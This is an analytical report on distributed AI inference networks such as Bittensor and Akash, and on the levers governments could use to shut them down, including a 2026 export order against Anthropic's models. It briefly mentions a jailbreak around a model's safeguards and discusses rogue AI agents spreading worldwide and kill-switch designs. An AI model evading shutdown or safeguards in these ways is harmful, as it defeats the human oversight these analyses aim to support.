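# Points of leverage over token-incentivized decentralized inference networks

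## How a distributed inference network works

A distributed inference network runs trained AI models on computers that belong to many separate owners. Inference is the computation a model does to respond to a request, such as a question or a document to summarize. For large language models, this takes powerful graphics processors (GPUs), and most of it happens in data centers that a single company owns or rents. The GPU owners in a distributed network may be hosting firms with spare capacity or hobbyists with a few cards. Three of these networks, Bittensor, Akash and io.net, pay the owners in a crypto token, a digital asset that people can send to each other and usually sell on an exchange. In a fourth, Petals, volunteers lend their machines without pay.

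Anyone trying to shut down such a network would have to gain control of some part of it, and the parts differ in who runs them and how long the others can keep working without them. Node operators run the machines that do the inference. Bittensor calls them miners, Akash calls them providers, and Petals calls their machines servers. The role is largely permissionless, meaning that anyone who meets the published technical and financial conditions can take it up without approval. Customers usually reach the network through a front end, which is a website, an app or an API (an interface through which one program calls another). The network also has a ledger, a shared record on a blockchain of who has registered, who owes what and which rules apply. Many computers hold identical copies of the ledger, and some of them, called ledger validators, add new entries in batches known as blocks.

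### A request on Bittensor

Bittensor is a set of separate markets, or subnets, that share one ledger. Whoever registers a subnet owns it and decides what its miners have to produce and how to judge it. According to Bittensor's *The network*, the product can be inference, storage, predictions or anything else the owner specifies, so only some subnets do inference. The best known of those is Chutes (subnet 64), which sells access to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

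Suppose a customer wants such a model to summarize a contract. The request first reaches a front end, typically a web API run by the subnet's owner or one of its scoring validators. Scoring validators test miners and give them the scores that set their pay. In the layout described in Bittensor's older documentation, only scoring validators accept outside traffic, and only they may connect to miners. The validator looks up a miner in the subnet's directory, the "metagraph", and its client program sends the contract to a server program on the miner's machine, as Bittensor's *Understanding Neurons* describes. The miner runs the model and returns the summary along the same route. None of these steps writes anything to the ledger.

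The validator rates the miners under the subnet owner's rules and submits its ratings to the ledger. At the end of each cycle, which by default lasts 360 blocks (about 72 minutes), the ledger's software combines the ratings from all the subnet's scoring validators into one share for each miner and pays the miners accordingly. As Lui and Sun (2025) describe in *Bittensor Protocol*, the task and the judging happen off the ledger, while the ledger holds the stakes, the scores and the formula that turns scores into rewards. Each owner designs the off-ledger part, so a real subnet can depart from the standard route, for instance by using a central gateway that sends requests directly to miners.

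A customer pays whoever runs the front end, while the miner receives newly created tokens in proportion to its score. The miner would keep receiving tokens even on a day with no customers, as long as the scoring validators kept testing.

### Tokens, stake and emissions

Those newly created tokens are called emissions. Bittensor's software creates its main token, TAO, on a fixed schedule, up to a hard cap of 21 million. Bittensor's *Emissions* gives the current rate as 0.5 TAO per 12-second block, or about 3,600 a day, after a halving in December 2025. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026), a study of subnet token prices, puts the value of those emissions at about $1.2 million a day, based on the March 2026 price of roughly $345 per TAO. Maymin is a finance professor who also co-owns a Bittensor project.

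Miners receive this TAO only indirectly. Each subnet has its own token, which Bittensor calls alpha, and a pool where people can swap alpha for TAO and back. New TAO goes into the subnets' pools, in shares that depend mainly on the smoothed price of each subnet's alpha, and each subnet pays its participants in alpha. A miner who needs dollars for electricity must therefore sell alpha for TAO in the pool and then sell the TAO for dollars, normally on an exchange.

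Both Lui and Sun and Maymin describe the division of a subnet's emissions as fixed: 41% to miners, 41% to scoring validators and the people who back them, and 18% to the subnet's owner. It is now only the default. Bittensor lets each owner reset the shares, so long as miners get at least 33% and validators at most 50%, and an owner can also give up the owner's cut entirely. The sums for one subnet, Targon, show what the default means in practice:

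- Targon creates 1 alpha per block for its participants, hence 360 alpha per cycle.
- The miners' 41% is 147.6 alpha. At the August 2026 pool price of 0.0566 TAO per alpha, that is worth about 8.4 TAO.
- A miner with a tenth of the total score gets 14.8 alpha, or about 0.84 TAO, every 72 minutes.

Payment goes to whoever holds a place on the subnet when the cycle ends. A miner that loses its place a minute earlier gets nothing for that cycle.

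Payouts are poor evidence that any inference took place. If a subnet's validators submit no valid scores, the software pays in proportion to stake instead, and if no miner earns anything in a cycle, the validators collect the miners' share.

Stake means tokens that someone has locked behind a participant. On Bittensor it decides who may score and how much each score counts. The software computes a participant's weight on a subnet as

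weight = alpha staked on the subnet + 0.18 × TAO staked on the root network,

where the root network is a common pool for TAO whose stake counts on every subnet. A validator with 1,000 alpha and 10,000 root TAO behind it has a weight of 2,800. Permission to score goes to the participants with the highest weights, up to 128 on a subnet by default. People who run no machine at all can put their tokens behind a validator and take a share of its earnings, so a large validator often votes with other people's money.

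### Two jobs with one name

"Validator" has two meanings on Bittensor, and the difference matters when looking for points of control. Scoring validators judge miners' work, while ledger validators write the blocks and declare them final, with no role in judging inference. Bittensor's *Chain consensus* describes the ledger validators as a closed group of approved members, which no one can join just by running a node or holding TAO. A block becomes final once more than two-thirds of the group's voting weight agrees. Bittensor plans to switch to selecting ledger validators by stake within roughly a year, but has not set a fixed date.

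Akash has only the validators that maintain the ledger, and *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain* (Daodu, 2026) reports about 100 of them. It doesn't need validators like Bittensor's to score providers' work, because customers choose their own providers and can leave if the service is poor.

### A lease on Akash

Akash customers rent hardware from a provider for the length of a deal. They can use it for many things, including inference.

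The customer posts an order describing the software to run, the hardware it needs and the most the customer will pay. Providers respond with bids. When the customer accepts one, the two have a lease, under which the provider runs the software for a price. The ledger records all three steps. Akash Network's *Akash on Shared Security* lists requests, bids and leases as the marketplace records it holds. The customer then sends the provider instructions for a container, a package containing a program and everything it needs to run. The provider's cluster, a group of machines managed together, starts the container. If the container holds a language model, the model gets its own network address, and the customer's users send their questions directly to it. One lease can cover millions of questions, none of which are recorded on the ledger.

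Customers pay from escrow, a deposit they lock up on the ledger, which is drawn down as the lease runs. Akash Network's *Akash Roadmap* describes leases as continuing until either side ends them. They also stop when the deposit runs out. Javed, in *Akash*, the network's own review of 2025, ranks these interruptions among customers' main frustrations, particularly for inference, where they mean lost requests. The network added low-balance alerts in response.

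Customers and providers used to agree on prices in Akash's token, AKT, whose value swings. A new payment model, complete since 23 March 2026, separates prices from the token's value. Under the plan Javed described in *Akash Network*, a report on the last quarter of 2025, customers destroy ("burn") AKT to create credits with a fixed dollar value, and providers receive stable pay.

Many customers see none of this. Akash's web console takes credit cards and manages the customer's crypto wallet, and developers can sign in with a GitHub or Google account. AkashML, which the core team launched in November 2025, also hides the leases. The customer picks an open-weight model, gets an API key and sends requests, much as with any commercial AI service. Both are front ends to a market that customers can also use directly if they are willing to manage a wallet and use the command line.

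This market may move to a different ledger. In a vote that ended on 2 November 2026, 97.3% of the AKT cast backed moving the token to Solana, a large public blockchain that many projects share. Daodu notes that the vote covered only the token. Orders, bids and leases stay on Akash's own ledger unless a second vote, which has not been scheduled, moves them.

### io.net and Petals

On io.net, a company matches customers to machines on its own servers, whereas Akash matches them through an open order book on a ledger. A customer opens an account on io.net's website and specifies what kind of GPU they want, how many, and for how long. The company's platform picks machines from suppliers who have installed its software, joins them into a cluster and gives the customer access. The customer then loads a model and sends requests to the rented GPUs, as on Akash. The Solana blockchain records payments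 in io.net's token, IO.

In Petals, each volunteer's machine holds a few consecutive layers of a large model, and a request passes through a chain of these machines until every layer has processed it. Petals has no token, payments or blockchain.

### What goes on the ledger and what does not

In all three paid networks, machines send requests and answers directly to each other over ordinary internet connections, and the ledger records registrations, scores and payments.

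| Network | Between machines, off the ledger | On the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Bittensor | Customers' requests, miners' answers, validators' test questions | Registrations, stake, scores, emissions |
| Akash | Container instructions, requests, answers | Orders, bids, leases, escrow, payments |
| io.net | Requests, answers, and the company's matching of customers to GPUs | Token payments |

Bittensor keeps prompts and answers off its ledger because recording them there would be too slow, take up too much storage and expose private data. The ledger adds a block every 12 seconds, while chatbot users expect the first words of an answer within a second or two. Every computer that keeps a full copy of the ledger must also store what each block contains, so if a user asked a model to summarize a contract, thousands of strangers would keep a copy of it.

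The machines still depend on the ledger, but only at intervals. A scoring validator on Bittensor needs it for the directory of miners, which changes as miners join and leave, and a miner needs it for a payout about every 72 minutes. An Akash provider needs it when a lease begins, when the lease ends and when the provider collects its money. A ledger outage between those times need not immediately stop the GPUs.

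How cleanly the two kinds of traffic separate depends on software design and can change. Akash's older, certificate-based login method tied access to a provider's API to the ledger, so customers could not manage their running software through the API while the blockchain was down for maintenance. A newer method lets the provider check a customer's signed pass against a stored copy of the customer's public key. According to Javed, the API now stays available during maintenance or congestion. This is the network's description of its own product, and no record of an actual outage supports it, but the mechanism is simple enough to make the claim believable. An engineer who wanted an inference network to keep working through ledger problems would also keep local copies of whatever else the machines need to look up.

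### How large the networks are

Maymin counted 128 active subnets on Bittensor in March 2026, twice the 64 that Lui and Sun found in February 2025. Each subnet has up to 256 participants, so the network has room for at most 32,768 registrations. This limit is a poor measure of inference hardware, because scoring validators occupy some of the places, many subnets have nothing to do with inference, and one place may have a whole rack of GPUs behind it or none. Lui and Sun also found 106,839 wallets that had acted as miners between March 2023 and February 2025, several times the number of places that existed at any one moment. The wallet count overstates the number of separate miners active at one time, because miners come and go and one person can hold any number of wallets.

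For Akash, Javed gives these figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments created | 553,848 | 3,135,110 |
| New leases | 123,342 | 126,025 |
| Deployments active at year's end | 4,294 | 1,330 |
| Customers' total spending | $1.38 million | $3.15 million |

The rise in deployments in the first row probably overstates the network's growth. Leases are a better measure of work done, and they barely grew. A deployment starts as a customer's request for capacity, and in 2025 there was only one new lease for every 25 new deployments. A spam attack that March may account for some of the increase in deployments.

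Javed interprets the drop in active deployments as a shift toward short inference jobs. Dividing the year-end count by the year's new leases suggests that leases lasted about four days on average in 2025, compared with nearly thirteen in 2024. This estimate is rough because it uses a single day's count to represent the whole year. It supports the claim that jobs got shorter, but doesn't show what the leases were for, and a September 2025 rule that closes free-trial deployments after 24 hours would also lower the average. Whatever the cause, a customer whose leases last four days needs the ledger far more often than one whose leases last for months.

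Customers who want computing pay for Akash's machines, while Bittensor subsidizes its machines with new tokens, which are worth only what buyers will pay for them. Akash's customers spent about as much in all of 2025 as Bittensor issues in under three days, valued at the March 2026 token price.

A network's advertised GPU count tends to include every GPU that operators have connected, but customers can rent only those that are online, free and of the right type at a given hour. Akash reported more than 1,000 GPUs in 2025 and an average utilization of 60%, which would leave roughly 400 free at a typical moment, spread across different GPU models and sites. A large open-weight model such as DeepSeek V3 usually needs at least eight high-end GPUs with fast links between them, so there may be few places where it could run on those 400. There are likely far fewer providers than GPUs. The plan for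 moving Akash's marketplace to Solana includes a six-week test with 25 or more operators, which suggests that the network has dozens or low hundreds of providers, though this is not a count.

Inference volume is measured in a different kind of token, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026) reports that seven providers with roots in crypto processed 226 billion text tokens a day, 7.5 times their January level. Their combined volume is about 1% of the roughly 25 trillion a day that Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports for OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many AI providers.

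Even that total overstates how much inference is distributed. Venice, a company that Miller describes as a reseller of other providers' inference, accounted for about 87 billion text tokens a day. It is the only one of the seven that EconoTimes names. The "crypto-native" total counts firms that issue a token together with networks of independent machines.

Ali (2026), in *Akash Runs Real AI Compute. AKT Can't Prove It Captures the Value*, reports 1.7 billion text tokens a day for Akash alone in July 2026, less than 0.01% of OpenRouter's volume. The true figure could be much higher. A front end such as AkashML can count the text that passes through it, but when a customer rents a GPU and runs a private model on it, the requests go straight to the container and only that customer can count them.

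## What it would mean to shut such a network down

"Shutting down" a distributed inference network can mean four different things:

- Running jobs stop: machines that were answering requests no longer answer them.
- New jobs cannot start: customers can't find a machine, or can't make a deal with its operator.
- Operators' pay stops: the machines may go on working, but their owners earn nothing they can spend.
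- The service does not return: the people who want it back fail to rebuild it.

Which of these matters depends on the reason for the shutdown. A government that believes a model is currently helping hackers attack a power grid needs to stop jobs that are already running. If it only wants to wear down an illegal business, it can wait for operators to run out of money and switch off their machines. Permissionless entry mainly affects whether the service returns, because new operators can replace those who leave as long as the network still pays them and customers can reach them.

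A lever is a person, firm or component whose action, voluntary or forced, would reduce the inference a network does. Its reach is the share of the network's inference that it affects, and its speed is how soon inference falls after the lever is used. Forcing the action requires legal power, which depends on where the people in control live and which laws apply to them. Levers also differ in how long their effect lasts once customers and operators start looking for a way around it.

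### An invented case: a court closes a website

Suppose a network like Akash has 100 operators with one machine each. Each machine is on a four-day lease, and the leases end at evenly spaced times. Ninety of the 100 customers use one company's website, and the other ten deal with the ledger directly. At noon on Monday a court orders the company to close the site, and the company does so within minutes.

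Five minutes later, all 100 machines are still working, because requests go straight from customers to containers. But customers who depend on the site can't renew when their leases end. By noon on Wednesday, 50 leases have run out and five of the 50 customers have renewed directly, so 55 machines are busy. By noon on Friday, only ten are busy. The operators earn their usual pay while their leases last. On Saturday a developer in another country puts a copy of the site online, and within days most of the machines have customers again.

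The closure blocked 90% of new jobs almost at once, but it stopped no running jobs, and its effect lasted less than a week. The drop in total inference depended heavily on lease length, and with four-month leases it would have been less than 4% before the copy appeared. Bittensor's miners would have kept their pay throughout, since emissions continue on days without customers.

### The order of 12 June 2026

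Pressure on a company is much more effective when the company controls the model as well as the website. On 9 June 2026 the US company Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, it received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. A US official confirmed to Reuters that the Commerce Department had issued the order, according to The Block's *Venice and Morpheus tokens climb* (2026).

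Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although the order did not tell it to cut off Americans. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company did this because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to a first group of US organizations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. The Fortune report *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) confirms both the order and the restoration.

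Within hours, the order had stopped both running and new jobs on the two models, including access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. It did not affect Anthropic's other models, so the company kept selling most of its products. The two models stayed down until the government reversed its decision, and users had no way to restore them sooner.

Legal compulsion mattered here because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. The company obeyed the order the same day. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the order an escalation in the US use of export controls.

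Such an order would achieve much less against an open-weight model. Only Anthropic could restore Fable 5, because it had never published the model's trained parameters, or weights. If the model had been open-weight, anyone with a copy and enough GPUs could have kept running it. Galaxy (2026), a crypto investment firm, told clients on 15 June that the first protection against losing access is open weights, which "require no crypto at all". A distributed network adds access to GPUs for people who don't own any. Galaxy sees further protection in designs like that of Pluralis, a startup whose participants each hold only part of a model, so that none can withdraw it. Pluralis was then training a model with 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of the leading labs.

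Even a company that controls all its own machines may find it hard to stop a model. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that powerful AI systems run across many computers, with "no single plug to pull". AI companies are therefore building layered defenses that detect suspicious behavior, stop agents and cut off their resources. Doing the same on a distributed network would require many separate owners to cooperate.

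### What the token rally showed

Traders bet that the order would help networks with no such company at the center. Bittensor's TAO rose as much as 30% within 12 hours, according to The Defiant's *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI*, and about 39% over the following days, to nearly $283. By 18 June it had lost more than half of that gain, falling to about $236, but it was still up 11% on the week. Akash's AKT gained 18% over the same week, while bitcoin slipped 0.8%. Some of the moves took little money. The Block reports that the token of Morpheus, a smaller network, rose 21% in a day on less than $300,000 of trading.

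The rally is weak evidence that people moved their AI work to these networks, because buying TAO on an exchange doesn't send a request to any miner. Buying can add to supply by raising the token's price, which makes miners' pay worth more in dollars, but it doesn't show demand for their services. Galaxy attributed the gains largely to speculators, even though it may hold such assets and was broadly enthusiastic about the sector.

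Revenue at the Bittensor subnet Chutes is a more direct measure. According to DefiLlama, which tracks crypto projects' finances, it was $494,548 in May, $375,758 in June and $380,525 in July, the first full month after the order. July's revenue was 23% lower than May's.

Demand for Chutes could have risen without raising revenue if Chutes lacked the GPUs to meet it. TAO Daily's *Jon Durbin Explains Chutes' Next Phase as the GPU Market Tightens* reports that Chutes' stock of GPUs had shrunk by about two-thirds since December. Chutes (2026) reported in July that it was earning a record $340,000 per trillion text tokens, with a 90-day average of $282,000. Dividing July's revenue by those two figures gives roughly 36 to 44 billion text tokens a day, far below the roughly 160 billion that Chutes once served in a single day. So paid use of Chutes did not surge after the order, though demand may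 have exceeded its capacity.

There are also reasons to doubt that many Fable users would have switched. Anthropic's other models were still available, and Venice, which advertised itself as an alternative, runs open models that test as less powerful than Fable. The EconoTimes figures show that demand for crypto-linked providers grew during 2026, but no evidence links that growth to a 19-day outage.

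### Whether there should be an off switch

Some crypto founders and investors saw the outage as an argument for AI that no government can turn off. The three quoted here all have a commercial interest in that argument. Illia Polosukhin, who co-founded the blockchain project NEAR and co-wrote the 2017 paper behind modern language models, told The Defiant that the US government had shown it could ban any US-made internet product "on the whim". He wants inference to run on a permissionless network of machines, with users' prompts encrypted end to end. Jake Brukhman, whose firm CoinFund invests in decentralized AI, said that companies developing AI are "highly susceptible to government pressure" and that he wants a counterbalance. Erik Voorhees, the founder of Venice, responded to a prediction that AI platforms would have to check users' citizenship by writing, "There's a reason we built Venice."

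Their case assumes that a network can do without any person or firm that a government could compel. Critics dispute this assumption for Bittensor, whose decentralization they call theatre, and it is plainly doubtful for Venice, a company that a court could order to close. MetaTrader's *Is Decentralized AI About to Have a Moment?* points out that the people who run validators are also subject to the laws of the places where they live.

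Even if prompts are encrypted, the owner of a machine can still unplug it. But encryption makes narrow orders harder to obey, because an operator who can't read prompts can't block only the dangerous ones. Anthropic had a similar problem in June, when it cut off everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals.

Chutes has a plan for surviving a ban in one country. *Last Week in Chutes* (Khan, 2026) describes a future federation of service providers in places such as the United States, Britain and Singapore, all using the same pool of GPUs. If one country restricts a model, the provider there would stop serving it and pass its share of the computing capacity to a provider elsewhere that can lawfully continue. The company says the network must first "evolve beyond one operating company". The plan also requires that at least one country with a willing provider still allows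 the model, and that the GPUs stay out of reach of the countries that ban it.

Haseeb Qureshi, a managing partner at the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, also wants censorship resistance, but he worries that cheap frontier AI without safeguards would give everyone, including hostile states, the means to mount cyberattacks. "I don't want North Korea to have Mythos," he told The Defiant. His warning applies only if models that strong become available outside the companies that built them. He also thinks training or running frontier models on scattered machines makes little economic sense at present. A state with its own GPUs would need only the weights, so a distributed network would matter most to attackers without their own hardware.

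How urgent this worry is depends partly on how good the available models are. Brukhman says open-weight models from Chinese labs are within a few percentage points of the frontier on public benchmarks. Jesus Rodriguez, an AI entrepreneur who founded the crypto data firm Sentora, says the gap between the leading labs and decentralized models has widened. Both could be right, because an inference network can run a model that a large company trained in its own data center.

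In its statement on the order, Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, want a far broader power to stop AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they define an "Off Switch" as the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI development and deployment worldwide. They argue that humanity should build this capacity even if it has not yet agreed to use it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) concludes that all the plans it examines require substantial control over AI chips. Most also require limits on the open release of models, since control could become impossible once copies spread.

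MIRI's proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have governments locate AI chips and gather them in monitored facilities. It covers any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a common type of data-center GPU. The plan requires governments to agree and to know where the chips are, whereas Chutes's federation depends on governments disagreeing about which models to allow.

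Distributed networks would be an awkward case for such a treaty. An operator with eight H100s, enough to run many open-weight models, would be at half the treaty's limit. Akash's 1,000-plus GPUs would probably exceed the limit many times over if inspectors counted them together, but many of its operators might fall below it individually. If the limit applied to each operator separately, a network that anyone can join without permission could keep growing by adding small operators.

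Two reports from RAND, a US policy research organization, consider how to respond to an emergency already under way. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme responses to a rogue AI that has spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI tools deployed against it. Vermeer chose options that one government could, in principle, carry out quickly by itself, so unlike MIRI's treaty they don't require all large-scale computing to be made stoppable in advance. A global internet shutdown would cut customers off from every network described here, along with nearly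 every other online service, but a model running entirely on one owner's machine could continue to work.

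## What permissionless entry is and what it limits

Distributed networks let anyone join only in particular roles, which weakens supporters' common argument that nobody can stop these networks because anyone can join. On Bittensor, anyone who pays the fee can become a miner, but the ledger validators are a closed group. On io.net, strangers can offer their GPUs, but the company's software assigns them to customers. A government seeking leverage would do best to start with the roles that few people can fill.

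### Grades of openness

Computer scientists have defined "permissionless" precisely for one task, keeping many copies of a ledger in agreement. In *Permissionless Consensus*, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023) classify ledger protocols by how much information each has about who is running it at a given moment.

| Grade | What the software can assume about current participants | Example protocol |
|---|---|---|
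| Fully permissionless | Nothing | Bitcoin |
| Dynamically available | They are all on a changing list, but some people on the list may be absent | Ouroboros |
| Quasi-permissionless | Every honest participant on the changing list is present | Algorand |
| Permissioned | The participants are those on a list fixed at launch | Tendermint |

In the middle two grades, people usually get onto the list by locking up tokens. According to *Nakamoto Consensus from Multiple Resources* (2025), a dynamically available protocol needs at least one honest person on the list to take part, while a quasi-permissionless protocol needs every honest person on the list to do so.

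An open ledger has to cope with participants who are unknown in advance, come and go at will, and may each use any number of identities (called "sybils"). Designers accept these difficulties so that no person or small group can "turn it off", as Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden put it. They also prove that if registered participants can drop out freely and messages can take unpredictably long to arrive, no protocol can guarantee that the participants reach agreement, even when all of them are honest. The software can't distinguish people who have left from people whose messages are late. If every honest registered participant stays online, agreement becomes possible, provided dishonest participants hold less than a third of the stake.

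Inference mostly avoids this problem. An Akash provider can answer a customer's question without reaching agreement with other providers, so a network can admit node operators much more freely than ledger validators. The formal grades don't cover node operators, but Bittensor's miners resemble the dynamically available case, because the ledger lists them and some of the listed machines may be off.

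Some people argue that any system with a token is permissioned, because a newcomer needs someone to sell them the token. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden reply that being unable to buy enough ether, one of the largest cryptocurrencies, is about as far-fetched as being unable to buy Bitcoin mining hardware. Their reply is weaker for a small token that trades in only a few places.

### What a newcomer has to do

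A newcomer to Bittensor picks a subnet and pays a nonrefundable registration fee in TAO. Nobody reviews the application. According to Bittensor's *Mining*, the default fee halves every 72 minutes, and each registration multiplies it by 1.26, between a minimum of 0.0005 TAO and a maximum of 100 TAO. Three registrations double the fee, so a steady three every 72 minutes, or 60 a day, would leave it roughly where it started. Starting from the minimum, worth about 17 cents at the March 2026 token price, about 53 registrations in quick succession would push the fee to the maximum, worth $34,500.

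Each subnet also has only 256 places. Validators that do the scoring can take up to 64 of them, according to Bittensor, leaving at least 192 for miners. When a subnet is full, each newcomer replaces the participant with the lowest earnings. New arrivals normally can't be replaced during their immunity period, which lasts about 13.7 hours by default.

This eviction rule helps a subnet recover from a raid. If police unplug a miner, its earnings fall and it soon becomes the next to lose its place. At 60 newcomers a day, a subnet could fill all 192 miner places in just over three days without driving up the fee. The newcomers would earn less at first, because Bittensor's formula gives higher rewards to miners with a longer record. The subnet's owner can change how quickly the fee rises and falls, so one person can make joining the subnet slower or more expensive.

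Akash requires less upfront. A provider registers on the ledger, publishes its capacity, prices and location, and runs software that watches for orders. It locks up AKT only while it has active bids or leases, according to Akash Network's *Providers & Leases*. Own Your Mind, a newsletter that reviews decentralized AI projects, found that providers don't have to prove their identity.

Customers can set stricter requirements for providers than the ledger enforces. Akash Network's *Trusted Providers* describes the original design, in which any publicly trusted party could vouch for providers, and customers could limit their orders to providers approved by a party of their choice. Providers could join without an audit, which served as a recommendation to customers.

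That is still true, but Akash Network sets demanding conditions for its official "audited" badge. A provider needs at least 64 processor cores, 128 GiB of memory and 500 megabits per second of bandwidth in each direction, though operators with smaller GPU machines can join a separate program. The provider must pass a benchmark that often takes about an hour, and a human reviewer checks the results. The provider must also publish its organization's name, a contact email, its country and city, and its internet provider on the ledger. Investigators could use these entries to find and contact Akash's more serious operators.

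Akash Network's planned replacement, *AEP-86*, would sort providers into five levels of trust. The lowest, "Permissionless", requires only a valid registration and a server that responds. The next requires officially signed software and a known operator, and the top three also require a deposit that the provider can lose for misrepresenting its hardware. Auditors approved by the network's governance would assign the levels. In Overclock Labs' *Core Engineering* (2026), Akash's core developers asked the community fund to pay for about 290 hours of work on the system. Anyone could still join at the lowest level, but if most customers insisted on a higher one, auditors could cut off a provider's income without removing it from the network.

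On io.net, a supplier installs the company's closed-source program, stakes at least 200 IO per chip (adjusted for the GPU model) and passes a 12-hour test, according to Own Your Mind's *io.net review*. The machine must then solve a puzzle every hour. io.net's *Proof of Work* describes the puzzle as finding a number that fits a set pattern, which takes a lot of computation but is easy to check. The system also confirms that the GPU has as much memory as its owner reported. A machine that fails may lose its rewards and its chance of being hired. A supplier needs nobody's approval to apply but depends on io.net to stay, because the company can change the test or block a device.

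### A scorecard of 14 networks

Own Your Mind's *Distributed hardware, centralised control* (2026) gives each of 14 compute networks a score out of 20, based on who runs the machines, who owns the hardware and whether anyone can take part. The 14 do not include Bittensor or Petals.

| Score | Networks |
|---|---|
| 14 to 16 | Flux (16), Morpheus (15), Nosana (14), Golem (14) |
| 9 to 12 | Akash (12), Theta (12), Flock (11), Gensyn (10), io.net (10), NuNet (10), Aethir (9), Heurist (9) |
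| 6 to 8 | Phala (8), Render (6) |

A network can have many machines and still score low. Render had about 15,670 registered operators but came last because operators need approval to join. Flux came first with roughly 7,000 nodes.

The *Freedom Score Methodology* from the newsletter Own Your Mind gives a network 5 to 8 if it has several operators under the control of one company or foundation, and 9 to 12 if node operation is open but some central dependencies remain. It gives blockchain records more weight than a project's documents, and those documents more weight than outside reporting. The newsletter acknowledges that the exact score within each range is an editorial judgment.

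The newsletter discloses that it holds AKT, GLM, GRASS, MOR and RENDER. Four of the scored networks, Akash, Golem, Morpheus and Render, use tokens on that list. Those four average 11.75 points, compared with 10.9 for the other ten. The scores show little sign of favoritism, since one of the four came last, but the sample is too small to rule it out.

The scores are a poor guide to how hard a network would be to shut down. io.net scores only two points below Akash, yet Own Your Mind's review concludes that io.net's compute network stops if the company's servers go down. The review is also inconsistent. It cites 327,000 "verified" GPUs to justify the 10, but elsewhere it gives 327,000 as the number registered and about 6,720 as the number verified each day. In September 2026 Own Your Mind rechecked all 44 of its reviews against blockchain records and changed the scores in 22, so some of the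 June scores may be out of date.

### How newcomers replace lost machines

A simple model shows how much protection open entry gives. Suppose *e* new nodes join each day, a fraction *m* of the existing nodes leave each day for ordinary reasons, and an authority forces out a further fraction *s*. The number of nodes, *N*, stops changing when arrivals equal departures, so that *e* = (*m* + *s*) × *N*. It therefore settles at

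N = e / (m + s).

| Situation | New nodes a day (e) | Ordinary exits (m) | Forced removals (s) | Nodes in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 20 | 2% a day | 0 | 1,000 |
| Steady removal | 20 | 2% a day | 8% a day | 200 |
| Fewer newcomers | 5 | 2% a day | 0 | 250 |
| Both | 5 | 2% a day | 8% a day | 50 |

A single raid doesn't change the long-run number of nodes, because it affects neither *e* nor *m*. But recovery can be slow. If a raid removed 900 of the 1,000 nodes and 20 newcomers kept arriving each day, the network would need about a month to get back to 500 nodes and nearly four months to reach 900. A raid might therefore be enough for a government that only needed to stop inference for a week.

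Steady removal lowers the long-run number of nodes for as long as it continues. The authority would have to remove about 80 nodes on the first day, when the network has 1,000, and 16 a day once it had shrunk to 200. If entry also fell to five a day, the authority would eventually need to remove only four a day to hold the network at 50. Discouraging newcomers therefore makes enforcement less work as well as more effective. Even with no removals, the drop in entry would shrink this network to 250 nodes.

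The values of *e*, *m* and *s* are unknown, and they affect each other. On Bittensor, total emissions don't fall when miners leave, so if four-fifths of a subnet's miners disappeared, the rest would earn about five times as many tokens on average. That would attract newcomers as long as the token kept its value. Akash has no such automatic bonus, though scarcity could let its remaining providers charge more. But a crackdown also frightens people, which raises ordinary exits and deters newcomers.

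Some evidence suggests that Bittensor attracts many newcomers in normal times. Lui and Sun counted 106,839 miner wallets over nearly two years, or about 150 new ones a day across the network. The number of new operators was probably much lower, and none of them joined during a crackdown.

The model also assumes that an authority removes a constant share of the nodes. An agency with a fixed staff might instead remove a fixed number each day. At 16 a day, the network in the example would again settle at 200 nodes. At 20 a day, removals would match arrivals, and ordinary exits would shrink the network toward zero. Open entry lets a network recover from a one-off removal, but a sustained campaign can remove nodes as fast as they join, particularly if fewer people want to join.

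### Does open entry make a network unstoppable?

Letting anyone join can make a network unstoppable only if the newcomers bring working GPUs. In April 2024, io.net discovered that many of the GPUs trying to connect to its network were fake. Its founder and then chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, put the number at about 1.8 million, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. He said that people were faking GPUs to collect future rewards. io.net was about to launch its token, and suppliers expected a share.

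The company's public count had recently passed half a million nodes. Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop* recounts how Shadid's post-mortem reduced it. Tests first cut the count to 120,000 "verified" nodes, but some of those were also fake. The final count was around 12,000 real, active GPUs that customers could use in clusters, less than 3% of the original number. Some of the fakes were virtual GPUs that people had bought. Others existed only on io.net's public dashboard, where someone had used leaked user IDs to display them.

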